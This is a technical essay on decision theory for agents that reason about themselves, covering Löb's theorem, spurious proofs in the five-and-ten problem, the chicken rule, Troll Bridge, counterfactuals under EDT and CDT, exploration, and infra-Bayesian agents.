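1. Suppose PA proves L. PA can check that proof, so it also proves "PA proves L". Combining this with L gives a proof of S. So if PA proves L, PA proves S.
2. By assumption, PA proves that if PA proves S, then S. Putting this together with the first step gives "if PA proves L, then S".
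3. That is exactly what L states, and PA can follow all of this reasoning, so PA has now proved L.
4. Since PA proves L, it also proves S.

If S is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, then "if PA proves S, then S" means that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA could prove its own consistency only if it could prove that 0 = 1. This is Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

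### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) applies the theorem to a very simple choice. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and the world program returns the value of the bill the agent takes. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof that taking the $5 leads to x dollars and taking the $10 leads to y dollars, where x is greater than y. It takes the $5 if it finds such a proof and the $10 otherwise.

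One would expect it to find no such proof. But let S be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0". Then:

1. Suppose PA proves S.
2. The agent searches long enough to find a proof of S.
3. Since $5 is more than $0, it takes the $5.
4. The world returns $5, so the first half of S is true.
5. The agent doesn't take the $10, so "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0" has a false "if" part. The second half of S is therefore true as well.
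6. So if PA proves S, then S. PA can carry out the reasoning in the first five steps, so it proves this conditional.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.
8. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The proof has no mistake, and S is true. The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would get it nothing, and that statement is true only because the agent takes the $5. *Embedded Agency* calls this a *spurious proof*. Searching longer only makes the agent more likely to find this proof. The agent also never takes the $10, so it never sees what would happen if it did.

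*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* simplifies the argument further. An agent can drink coffee, worth 1, or destroy itself, worth −100. Its rule is to destroy itself if it can prove that it will, and to drink coffee otherwise. A proof that it will destroy itself would make it do so, so by Löb's theorem it does. The flaw in this rule is obvious, since a proof that you will do something is no reason to do it. The agent with the two bills follows much the same rule for the $5, but the comparison of dollar amounts makes the flaw harder to see.

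Benja Fallenstein noticed this danger before anyone else did, according to *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. The agent described there receives such a proof from outside instead of finding one by chance. It checks that the proof is valid, then takes whatever action the proof shows to be best. A malicious supplier can give it a valid proof in favour of a bad action, and checking for errors won't protect the agent because the proof has none.

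The agent in *Embedded Agency* needs a proof only to take the $5. A more symmetric design would look for any proofs about what the bills are worth and take the better one. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows that this agent can still fail if it knows enough about the order in which it searches. Suppose it looks for a proof of "$10 → $0" before it looks for a proof of "$10 → $10", and keeps whichever it finds first. If PA proved that the agent takes the $5, PA would also prove "$10 → $0", and the agent would find that proof first and take the $5. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore does prove that the agent takes the $5. The argument would fail if the agent couldn't tell which proof it would find first.

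Checking shorter proofs before longer ones works in this example because the shortest proofs about the bills are the sensible ones. But a spurious proof can be short too, and it doesn't get much longer when the world becomes harder to predict. *Embedded Agency* illustrates this by replacing the world program with a convoluted one that gives the same results. The sensible proofs get longer because they have to work through all the extra code, which a spurious proof can bypass.

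Making the agent slightly unsure of its situation doesn't reliably help either. If it is 95% confident that it faces this choice, the same proof can still work within that 95%. If it is unsure only about its hardware, it may again conclude that it would take the other bill only if it were malfunctioning.

### Playing chicken with the universe

The standard repair came from Vladimir Nesov, who worked on these problems with Slepnev. His first explicit version was "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, built it into an agent with three steps:

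1. If PA proves that the agent won't take some action, it takes that action at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action, it finds a utility that PA proves will follow.
3. It takes the action with the highest utility.

If some action has no provable utility, Slepnev instructs the agent to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair". People call the first step "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule, because the agent threatens to do the opposite of whatever PA proves about it.

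With this rule, the agent takes the $10. Suppose PA proved "$10 → $0". PA can also prove "$10 → $10" directly from the code of the world. The agent can't receive both amounts, so PA would prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. The chicken rule would then make the agent take the $10, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, it doesn't prove "$10 → $0". The third step of the numbered argument above fails, because a proof of S no longer makes the agent take the $5.

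Slepnev uses the same reasoning for Newcomb's problem. The world's code can be used to prove that taking one box leads to $1,000,000 and taking both leads to $1,000. If PA also proved that taking one box leads to $42, it would prove that the agent doesn't take one box, and the agent would then take one box. So the agent finds only the real amounts, and it takes one box.

Someone who trusts PA can work out in advance what this agent will do. PA can't prove that prediction, because it can't prove its own soundness. Slepnev describes this as putting determinism "just out of the formal system's reach". The agent is still deterministic, but PA can't rule out any of the agent's possible actions.

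Benson-Tilsen found that, for simple agents like these, if the designer knows only which actions and outcomes are possible, the only search order that guarantees the best result is one that starts with an outcome at least as good as any that could occur, for every action. A proof that the agent won't take an action would then make that action look unbeatable, and the agent would take it. This is another form of the chicken rule, and it explains why Soares and Fallenstein's agent was safe when it started from the best outcome.

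### What the repair costs

The agent avoids spurious proofs by making sure it can't know what it will do. Benson-Tilsen calls this "not wholly satisfactory", since the agent seems to be sabotaging its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule doesn't carry over neatly to agents that use probabilities, either. The obvious version is to take any action with probability zero, but in one framework this may give such actions only an infinitely small probability, which leaves the agent with little to reason from.

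Real programs also have no halting oracle, so they must stop searching at some point. Slepnev objected to an earlier design that looked only for proofs up to a certain length. He called the limit a "magic constant" because nothing in the world program determines what it should be. If the limit is too low, the agent misses the real consequences of its actions.

A limited agent that uses the chicken rule has to search through longer proofs about its own actions than about its payoffs. Suppose it accepts any proof about its payoffs that is at most a million lines long. It might find a spurious proof of "if I take the $10, I get $0" that just fits within this limit. Adding the easy proof of "if I take the $10, I get $10" proves that the agent won't take the $10, but the combined proof may be slightly longer than a million lines. If the agent applies the chicken rule only to proofs of up to a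 million lines, it will miss this one.

The agent's ignorance of its own action also depends on its limited computing time in this case. Its whole run is a finite calculation, so a long enough proof can trace every step and establish what it does. The agent can't search far enough to find that proof, but a predictor with more computing time can.

Limited agents can still do well in simple problems. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* describes a time-limited agent that looks for the highest minimum payoff it can prove. In Newcomb's problem, given enough time, it proves that taking one box yields at least $1,000,000. If its logic is sound, it can't end up with less than the best minimum it has proved, so it takes one box.

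The chicken rule has a subtler effect on the agent's hypotheticals. PA can prove from the agent's code that the agent would take the $5 only if PA had proved that it wouldn't. So in the hypothetical where the agent takes the $5, PA has proved something false. This is harmless with the bills, because their value doesn't depend on what PA proves, but it is easy to invent a case where the payoff does.

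### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents such a case. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but it can also stay off. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a "dumb reason", which in the simplest version means crossing when PA is inconsistent.

| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 10 | −10 |
| Don't cross | 0 | 0 |

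Nearly every mathematician believes that PA is consistent, so the bridge is almost certainly safe. Suppose the agent uses Slepnev's three steps and applies the chicken rule to crossing first. Let T be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose PA proves T, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. PA also proves that not crossing is worth 0, which is better than −10. So the agent can't have crossed just by comparing these two values.
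3. PA might have proved some higher value for crossing as well. But then it would have proved two different results of crossing, and therefore that the agent doesn't cross. The chicken rule would have applied before any comparison.
4. Either way, the agent crossed because of the chicken rule, which means PA had proved that it wouldn't.
5. PA can confirm from the agent's code that such a proof makes it cross. PA therefore proves both that it crosses and that it doesn't, so PA is inconsistent.
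6. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
7. So if PA proves T, then T. PA can carry out this reasoning too, and by Löb's theorem it proves T.
8. The agent compares −10 for crossing with 0 for not crossing, and it doesn't cross.

The chicken rule blocks proofs that start from "the agent won't do this". The Troll Bridge proof instead assumes that the agent crosses, and uses the rule to explain how that could have happened. Demski calls this a catch-22, since dropping the rule would bring back the five-and-ten problem, which is much more common than Troll Bridge.

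Stronger axioms let the agent solve some problems, but they don't remove the difficulty. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* reports that, for a certain class of problems about provability, agents with the chicken rule and agents that search from the best outcome down both choose optimally if they have a strong enough axiom about consistency. If the agent could assume that PA is consistent, it could prove that this bridge is safe. But the troll could then test the agent's enlarged set of axioms instead, and the agent would face the same problem.

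### Is it a mistake not to cross?

Demski objects to the proof-based agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up if it crossed. He thinks the agent should be unsure, but it reasons as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He accepts its decision to stay where it is, because it acts only on what it can prove and can't prove that its own logic is consistent.

He thinks the error is plainer in an agent that uses probabilities and gives probability 1 to whatever it can prove. The agent crosses if it gives crossing probability zero, which is its version of the chicken rule, and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected utility. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for the first reason. Suppose the agent has proved that crossing leads to −10. Crossing then has the lower expected utility, so the agent could cross only because it gave crossing probability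 zero, and the troll would blow up the bridge. Löb's theorem again turns this argument into a proof that crossing leads to −10.

An agent that can weigh risks should refuse to cross only if an explosion is likely enough to outweigh the gain. If *q* is its probability that the bridge blows up, the expected payoff of crossing is 10(1 − *q*) − 10*q*, which is positive as long as *q* is below one half. If the explosion's payoff is −0.000001 instead of −10, crossing is worthwhile unless *q* is above about 99.99999%. The agent still won't cross, because the proof has already made *q* equal to 1. Demski also describes an agent that learns from repeated trips. It may cross safely many times, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and never crosses again.

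In the comments on *Troll Bridge*, one reader argued that the reasoning is sane. If I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea. Then I must have proved that I am consistent, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do, so the bridge will blow up. Demski agreed that this was a fair summary in English but answered with a chess example. A player sees that moving her queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the next few moves, so she decides against it. Her mistake is to judge what kind of player would make the move before working out what the move would lead to.

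The reader replied that a player whose skill varies from day to day might sensibly distrust a move that tempts her on her bad days. Demski conceded this, but still held that it makes no sense to expect to play badly after a move if the *only* reason for thinking the move bad is that expectation. He eventually granted that the proof-based agent might be reasoning sanely, but not the probabilistic one, which had no independent reason to think that crossing was dumb.

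Another commenter argued that an observer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should conclude that its logic is broken and expect an explosion. But in the commenter's view, that doesn't mean the agent should use the same inference when deciding whether to step on.

This resembles the smoking lesion, with inconsistency as the hidden fault that the action would reveal. Demski calls it "the real smoking lesion" and suggests that proof-based agents are a kind of evidential agent. Both kinds of agent evaluate an action by adding it to what they know, as if they had observed it, and seeing what follows. But the tickle defence doesn't obviously help here, because introspection couldn't show the agent that its logic is consistent.

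A program that always crosses without thinking gets 10 in the simplest version, assuming that PA is consistent, but its code is different from that of the agent with the three steps. For that agent, crossing is incompatible with PA being sound, so critics who say it could cross safely must imagine it crossing while PA remains sound, which is impossible. They are holding the consistency of arithmetic fixed, much as the two-boxer holds the contents of the box fixed. That seems easier to defend here, since no choice affects whether PA is consistent, but the material conditional doesn't require the agent to hold it fixed.

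Demski (2021), in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, would block the step where a proof that crossing is bad guarantees that the agent won't choose to cross. If the agent had a separate estimate of how good the outcome would be if it crossed, and that estimate could stay high despite the proof, the guarantee would fail and Löb's theorem could not be applied. Eisenstat originally offered Troll Bridge as an argument for such separate estimates.

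Demski still wants some limits on an agent's estimates of what would happen if it took an action. He argues that someone can offer a series of bets that guarantee a loss to any agent whose estimates differ from its ordinary conditional expectations. He proposes that the two should agree in real situations but that the agent shouldn't calculate one from the other, so that they can differ inside a hypothetical like the one in the Troll Bridge proof. He admits he hasn't constructed a theory that does this. He also considers letting the agent be a little careless about logic, which can block the proof by luck, but he finds it unprincipled to require careful reasoning everywhere except in this problem.

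### Changing the logic

A logic with a stricter "if" might help if the trouble comes from A → B being true whenever A is false. A *paraconsistent* logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything, isn't enough by itself. If A → B still means "A is false or B is true", a proof that the agent won't take the $10 still yields "$10 → $0". *Relevant* logics also require a real connection between the two parts of a conditional, so they could rule out the step from "it won't take the $10" to "the $10 is worth nothing". But the Troll Bridge proof doesn't rely on that step. It derives the explosion from how the agent could have come to cross, which is a real connection, though the wrong one for making a choice.

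Linear logic treats premises as resources that an argument uses up. From one dollar and a menu where coffee and tea each cost a dollar, one can derive a coffee or a tea, but not both. This is a natural way to represent a choice between options. It also restricts the reasoning behind Löb's theorem. The first step of the proof above uses the assumption "PA proves L" twice, and linear logic allows that only for premises marked as reusable.

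*Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* records an argument over how much such a system achieves. A critic said that the five-and-ten problem arises only because people use the logician's "if" in place of a counterfactual one. Almost any other approach would avoid the problem, he said, so avoiding it is little evidence that an approach is right. The proponent answered that the main aim had always been to describe an agent that has real options and also believes that a particular program determines its choice, rather than to solve this problem. She added that an evidential agent has trouble with the problem too, because once it is certain of taking the $5, its expected value for taking the $10 is undefined. The critic accepted that the problem was broader than he had thought, but still considered it a problem only for certain kinds of system.

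A more modest change keeps PA but replaces the conditional. *some constructions for proof based cooperation without loeb*, which is about programs that cooperate after reading each other's code, uses "if A is *provable*, then B" instead of "if A, then B". This helps an agent consider an action it won't take. PA may well be able to prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. But if PA is consistent, it can't prove that "the agent takes the $10" is unprovable, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. So the new conditional can't become provable merely because PA has refuted its "if" part. However, it describes something slightly different, namely what would happen if others could tell that the agent was going to act in a certain way. That suits a program trying to get another to cooperate better than it suits an agent choosing alone between two bills.

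Some later work uses probabilities instead of proofs. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when an agent will preserve its own way of deciding over time. Earlier researchers had studied this for agents that must prove their actions meet some standard. Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle, because such an agent can't prove in general that everything its successor proves is true. Stuart Armstrong noted that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and Demski and his co-authors study agents that maximise expected utility instead.

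## What an agent can learn about actions it never takes

Moving from proofs to probabilities doesn't by itself tell an agent what to expect from an action it is going to reject. An agent that predicts itself well gives such an action a probability close to zero, and conditioning on it means dividing by that number:

P(o | a) = P(o and a) / P(a)

The probability of an outcome o given an action a is P(o and a) / P(a). If P(a) is zero, this becomes 0/0, which is undefined. Soares and Fallenstein begin their case against evidential decision theory (EDT) with this problem. In a deterministic world, an accurate enough description assigns probability zero to every action the agent won't take, so the agent can't compare its options by conditioning on them.

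Yudkowsky and Soares write EDT so that it skips any action with probability zero. The formula then always gives an answer, but the answer can depend entirely on what the agent believed at the start. An agent that is certain it will take a $1 bill never considers the $100 bill beside it, so it takes the $1 and its forecast proves correct. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Wolfgang Spohn with pointing out in 1977 that extreme starting beliefs can make an EDT agent do anything, whatever else it knows about the world. They see the tickle defence and ratification as examples of this, since both can work by reducing the probability of taking one box to zero.

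A designer can't simply ban extreme beliefs, because the agent's beliefs include a forecast of what its own procedure will return when run on those beliefs. The better the agent reasons, the closer that forecast gets to zero or one.

An intervention doesn't have this problem, because it works no matter how unlikely the action is. But the agent still needs a model of the action's effects, and it won't get one from its own experience if it never picks up the $100 bill.

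### The cosmic ray

A small amount of uncertainty can be worse than none, as it was for the agent whose hardware had almost certainly failed if it turned right. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take a poor action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. For example, suppose a program takes a $5 bill unless a cosmic ray strikes its processor, which happens once in a million choices and makes it take a $10 bill instead. Repairing the processor costs $1,000.

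Given that the program takes the $10, it has certainly been hit, so its expected payoff is $10 − $1,000 = −$990. Given that it takes the $5, the payoff is $5. An EDT program therefore prefers the $5. Its probabilities are correct, and watching a billion more choices would confirm them. But as Soares and Fallenstein say, these probabilities describe what could in fact cause the program to take the $10, not what taking it would lead to.

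The kind of self-knowledge used in the tickle defence doesn't help this program. If it could inspect its processor and find no damage, the probability of its taking the $10 would fall from one in a million to zero, and its answer about what happens if it takes the $10 would go from misleading to undefined.

The usual remedy is to make the agent experiment. Suppose a random device makes the program take the other bill once in every thousand choices. Nearly all the occasions on which it takes the $10 are now experiments, and only about one in a thousand involves a damaged processor. The expected payoff of the $10 is about $10 − 0.001 × $1,000 = $9, so the program switches to it. This works only if experiments are at least about 200 times as common as cosmic rays. Otherwise, the damaged cases keep the average payoff too low for the program to switch.

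Machine learning researchers call this exploration, and most of them have a different reason for it. A gambler facing several slot machines tries the ones that look worse because what she learns will help her on later rounds. An agent that chooses only once has no later rounds, so it would be adding randomness just to make a fraction well defined, which Soares and Fallenstein find unsatisfactory.

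Forced experiments can also be disastrous. Demski points out in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that an agent which explores everything will eventually press any button that destroys the world. He prefers an agent that experiments only when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by experimenting. An environment may also react to the experiment itself. If the troll from Troll Bridge blows up the bridge only when the agent crosses as an experiment, an agent that starts out expecting to cross safely always does, while one that expects an explosion is blown up each time it crosses to test that belief.

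### Betting on mathematics

A program's output follows from its code, so a program that is unsure what it will do is often unsure about a mathematical fact. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this doubt, because it gives every provable statement probability 1 from the start. In 2016 Garrabrant and four colleagues published logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims nobody has yet proved or disproved and improves those probabilities over time.

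The method works like a market. For each claim there is a share that pays $1 if the claim is true, and the share's price is the claim's probability. Simple programs act as traders, each with its own strategy for spotting mispriced shares. The method sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, if the digits of some number look random to every trader, the price of "the billionth digit is a 7" should settle near 10 cents until someone calculates the digit. Demski says in the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* that such a reasoner is ideal in the sense that it has guarantees like this, but that a large enough finite computer could run it.

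An agent can use these prices to forecast its own action, and the forecast improves as the agent has more time to think. If it is going to take the $10, the price of "I take the $5" falls towards zero. Bets on what follows from taking the $5 are then hardly ever settled, so a trader with a foolish opinion about it loses almost nothing. The guarantees are therefore strong for beliefs about the action the agent takes but very weak for beliefs about the others.

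### When the predictor can't foresee the experiment

Exploration would fix this if the experiments were representative, but they aren't in Agent Simulates Predictor, a variant of Newcomb's problem. The agent has much more computing time than the predictor, so it can run her whole calculation and find out what she put in box B before it chooses. Its choice then gives it no further evidence about the box, so an EDT agent takes both. The predictor can't simulate the agent in full, but she can follow this short argument, so she leaves box B empty. The agent's extra computing power therefore leaves it with $1,000 instead of the million.

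Now let the agent experiment on rare rounds, picked by a calculation too long for the predictor to carry out. She predicts its usual choice every time:

| Usual choice | Box B | Usual payoff | Payoff from an experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both boxes | Empty | $1,000 | $0 (one box) |
| One box | Full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 (both boxes) |

If the predictor can't foresee when the agent will experiment with the action it usually rejects, the agent learns from its records that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. Whichever habit it starts with, it ends up taking both and finding box B empty. If the predictor could foresee the experiments, the agent would learn that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000.

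A similar result holds for ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards how good each action is. Bell, Linsefors, Oesterheld and Skalse showed in 2021 that when the environment responds to such a program's policy, the program can settle only on a ratifiable policy. Taking one box is not ratifiable for this kind of learner, as it was not for Jeffrey's agent.

One way around this is for the agent to decide early in its reasoning whether to experiment, using a calculation simple enough for the predictor to repeat. Her predictions then match the experiments. But the agent keeps reasoning afterward, and by the time it acts, it has worked out whether this round is an experiment. On an ordinary round, it again gives the rejected action a probability near zero.

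A proposed test environment isolates this difficulty. The agent forecasts what would happen if each action were taken. The environment usually carries out the action with the best predicted outcome, but occasionally picks one as an experiment. The agent starts with accurate beliefs about the whole set-up, including its own behaviour, and then receives an observation that can reveal whether this round is an experiment. Its score depends on the utility it gets and the accuracy of its forecast for the action carried out.

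An agent that ignores the observation can condition on each action without dividing by zero and does fairly well, but it loses any other information the observation contains. If it uses the observation, it learns whether it is experimenting, and some of its forecasts become undefined. The environment provides a way to score hypotheticals, but only for actions that someone eventually takes, and it doesn't provide a method for producing good ones.

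### Must a counterfactual be correct, or only learnable?

Demski came to think he had been asking too much. He had wanted to know which logical counterfactuals were correct, and he had doubted Eisenstat's arguments for keeping counterfactuals separate from conditional probabilities because Eisenstat didn't say. He gradually realised that Eisenstat didn't think an answer was needed. Demski compares this with probability theory, whose inventors would have made no progress if they had insisted on finding the right degree of belief for every situation. They laid down a few rules of coherence, such as that the probabilities of rain and no rain add up to 1, and left the rest to the individual.

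On this subjective theory, an agent may start with almost any opinions about what would happen if it acted differently. The minimal rule is that if the agent believes "if I did B, A would happen" and it then does B, A must happen. So an agent can test a counterfactual by taking the action in question. Demski works through a repeated Newcomb's problem to see whether an agent with poor counterfactuals would learn better ones. The small box holds $1, and the large box holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only the large one.

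The agent has two competing hypotheses. Under the physical hypothesis, the contents are the same whatever the agent chooses, so taking one box is worth $10 times the probability that the agent takes one box, and taking both is worth $1 more. Under the logical hypothesis, taking one box is worth $10 and taking both is worth $1.

| The agent's forecast of itself | Physical: one box / both | Logical: one box / both |
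|---|---|---|
| Sure to take both | $0 / $1 | $10 / $1 |
| Undecided (50%) | $5 / $6 | $10 / $1 |
| Sure to take one | $10 / $11 | $10 / $1 |

When the agent is sure what it will do, the hypotheses agree about that action and differ only about the other one, so the agent learns nothing from the round. An undecided agent seems better able to learn. If it takes one box and gets $10, the logical hypothesis was right and the physical one was off by $5.

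But the agent also has a standing belief about what taking both boxes would have paid. The physical hypothesis now puts this at $11, since the box turned out to be full. The logical hypothesis still puts it at $1. Nobody will ever see the answer, so the price can stay at about $11 for good, and a trader who bet on $1 has probably lost the stake. Demski suspects, but hasn't proved, that traders who back the logical hypothesis can't profit overall. If so, the agent could keep believing the physical hypothesis for ever, even though the logical one correctly predicts every payoff the agent receives.

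A conditional bet on what happens if the agent takes both boxes is cancelled and refunded when it takes one. Only bets about the action taken are settled, and the logical hypothesis wins those.

Eisenstat once defended the stubborn agent, arguing that it might suspect the predictor rewards taking one box as an experiment but wouldn't reward it as a settled habit. No experiment could refute that suspicion. Demski grants that learning is impossible in such a world, but he doesn't want a rule that lets the agent act on the suspicion in every situation, because it should be able to find out what a $10 bill is worth by picking it up. Eisenstat eventually accepted Demski's argument about bets that guarantee such an agent a loss.

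Demski would like something that, like a conditional bet, is refunded when its condition isn't met, but that a proof like the one in Troll Bridge can't force to a bad value. This requires giving up the fraction at the start of this section even when its denominator isn't zero. Philosophers have proposed treating conditional probability as basic so that it makes sense for events of probability zero, but Demski notes that they generally keep the fraction wherever it is defined.

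An agent never observes the results of actions it doesn't take, but a human supervisor could supply some of the missing evidence by reviewing the agent's expectations about those results and objecting to any that seem badly wrong. Demski thinks this feedback would have to be sparse, because nobody wants to comment on every option in every decision and people aren't very good at putting numbers on outcomes. The supervisor would also need to know which actions are dangerous.

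### Whose forecast is better?

Demski's proposal would make counterfactuals and conditional probabilities agree in practice. In the *MIRI/OP exchange*, he argues that EDT and CDT tend to agree anyway once agents have enough experience. His test for when an evidential agent takes one box is whether the predictor knows the agent's choice better than the agent does. This test would then apply to causal agents too.

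Suppose a predictor detects which way the agent is leaning and fills the box when the agent leans towards taking only one box. The agent leans each way equally often and follows its leaning 90% of the time. Over many rounds, the box is full 90% of the time when the agent takes one box and 10% of the time when it takes both. An agent that can't detect its own leaning sees a strong correlation between its choice and the box's contents, so under EDT it takes one box. An agent that can detect its leaning already knows what is in the box, so the tickle defence applies and EDT recommends taking both, as CDT does. Statisticians say the leaning "screens off" the act from the contents.

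If the predictor also foresees the 10% of cases when the agent goes against its leaning, the act still carries information that the agent lacks. The EDT agent keeps taking one box. Demski thinks a CDT agent that learns about causes from experience will do the same. However it varies its choices, the contents of the box vary with them, and no experiment it can run will show that the link isn't causal.

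He adds, correctly, that this relies on potentially contentious assumptions about how a causal agent learns. The philosopher's two-boxer doesn't infer causes from her winnings. She knows that the box was filled yesterday, and no run of payoffs will persuade her that her choice affects what is in it. The stubborn learner in the repeated game is also a causal agent, and it never gives up the physical hypothesis. So the two theories converge only for causal agents that will treat something as an effect of their choices because it reliably follows them.

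Garrabrant reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He thinks EDT and CDT agents that choose before receiving any observations disagree only if they have "weird non-Bayesian epistemics", because the tickle defence works for a well-behaved Bayesian. Unfortunately, he says, all real agents have weird epistemics, so the disagreement can't be ignored. The program in the cosmic ray example is a mild case. It predicts its own behavior almost perfectly, yet it loses $5 every time by using EDT, while an intervention would have valued the $10 bill at $10.

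### An agent that predicts itself

More recent work builds self-prediction into the agent from the start. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), by Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, most of them at Google, describes a learning agent whose hypotheses are about whole "universes". Each universe predicts both what the agent will perceive and what it will do. The paper's results are theorems about idealised agents.

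When the agent considers an action *a* after a history *h*, it first treats the action as evidence about which universe it is in:

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

Here λ is a universe, w is the weight the agent gives it, λ(a | h) is the probability of the action in that universe, and ρ(a | h) is the agent's overall forecast that it will take the action. The agent then predicts its rewards using the new weights and picks the action with the highest prediction, which makes this EDT. Under the causal alternative, the agent would change the weights only in response to what it perceives, not in response to the action.

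Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential rule because it allows forms of cooperation that the causal rule excludes, and because it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support interventions. They set FDT aside because it is hard to formalise in their setting and isn't closely related to such models. These are reasons of fit and convenience, and they don't resolve the philosophical objections to EDT.

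The rule comes from *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), which distinguishes conditioning on the next action from conditioning on a plan for all future actions. A plan that runs forever typically has probability zero, so conditioning on it is undefined without a cut-off. The paper also raises the possibility that an agent that conditions on plans could plan to do very improbable things if it rains, in order to make histories with rain less likely.

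The trouble at the start came from the denominator ρ(a | h). Meulemans and colleagues require it to be above zero for every action after every history, and call this a "grain of uncertainty". This is easy to arrange by including one universe in which everything happens at random. The agent must also give some weight to the true universe, which contains the agent itself and perhaps others like it. This is much harder, because adding the agent's best policy to its list of hypotheses changes its beliefs. That can change its best policy, and the new one may not be on the list. One solution builds on reflective oracles, which Fallenstein and colleagues described in 2015. These are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle.

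An agent that meets both requirements comes to predict its world and itself correctly. Meulemans and colleagues show what can happen when two such agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. Each agent cares only about the current round. The agents are identical but don't know it. Each starts by assigning probability α to the other being its copy, and assumes that if the other isn't a copy, its policy is an independent draw from a range of possible policies.

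With these payoffs, cooperating is better exactly when the agent is more than 50% sure it faces a copy. Both agents may defect at first, but each matching round is evidence that they are copies. Suppose α is 10% and an independently drawn policy has a 1% chance of defecting for ever against a defector, while the remaining 99% is halved with every round of mutual defection. After three rounds, each agent is about 45% sure that the other is a copy. After four, it is about 61% sure, and both cooperate from then on. If α had been below about 1%, they would have defected for ever.

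A causal learner can reach the same result. Meulemans and colleagues give it the hypothesis that its environment copies whatever it does, with the same starting probability α. As the same evidence accumulates, it starts to cooperate because it believes that its cooperation *causes* the other agent's. This belief is false, but nothing the agent observes will contradict it. This is the convergence Demski described, and here it depends on the causal agent giving the false hypothesis some starting probability. Meulemans and colleagues think the evidential agent's hypothesis is easier to justify, because a universe with two identical agents is simpler to describe than one with two different agents.

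The old problem returns when learning is complete. If both agents always cooperate and know it, the probability of defecting is zero and the agent's expectations about it are undefined. Meulemans and colleagues define them by taking the limit of a series of agents, each slightly less uncertain than the last, in which both players cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. As ε shrinks to zero, "if I defect, so will the other" stays true, and cooperation remains the best choice. But a series in which the agent defects alone with probability ε would lead to the same final behaviour. In that series, "if I defect, the other will cooperate" stays true, and defection looks better. Because the agents' actual behaviour is the same in both limits, choosing between them requires an assumption about how the agents are connected.

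Meulemans and colleagues prove a stronger result for more general environments, where the agent must also learn what its rewards are. For any set of deterministic policies, however bad, there are beliefs under which every agent is choosing optimally and never sees anything to contradict those beliefs. For example, an agent might be convinced that any departure from its routine would be catastrophic, so it never departs and never finds out whether that is true. The researchers conclude that learning has to include robust exploration, and that the ordinary motive of gathering useful information is often too weak to overcome such a conviction.

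### Preparing for the worst

Some actions that an agent avoids really would be catastrophic. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is designed for agents that can't list every possible world or sensibly assign each one a probability. The agent keeps a set of candidate models without weighting them, and picks the policy whose worst result across the set is best. Economists call uncertainty without probabilities Knightian uncertainty. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent keeps a record of the value it had expected from them, so that its later choices stay consistent with its earlier plans.

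In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a first working infra-Bayesian agent for very simple problems. With only one model in its set, the agent behaved exactly like a standard Bayesian learner, as it should. They also gave it a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the small box and up to $10 in the large one. If the predictor is right with probability *r*, taking one box is worth 10*r* and taking both is worth 1 + 10(1 − *r*), so taking one box is better when *r* is above 0.55. The agent switched to one box at that point and earned the best possible average at every level of predictor accuracy.

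Aryal and colleagues gave their agent the full table of payoffs, the predictor's accuracy, and the fact that the prediction depends on the agent's policy, and they note that there is nothing to learn in this setting. They present the agent as choosing the right action for the right reason, unlike EDT, but the experiment shows only that it calculates correctly once someone has told it how its choices and the prediction are connected.

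In another of their experiments, the agent does have to learn. It repeatedly pulls one of two levers, which give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, without being told which is which. In a "risky" world, the better lever also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent puts no probability on being in a risky world. The Bayesian agents put some probability on it, and Aryal and colleagues varied whether this belief was correct. The table gives results for the Bayesian agent that always pulls the lever it currently believes is best. Regret is the expected reward lost compared with a player who knows everything.

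| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

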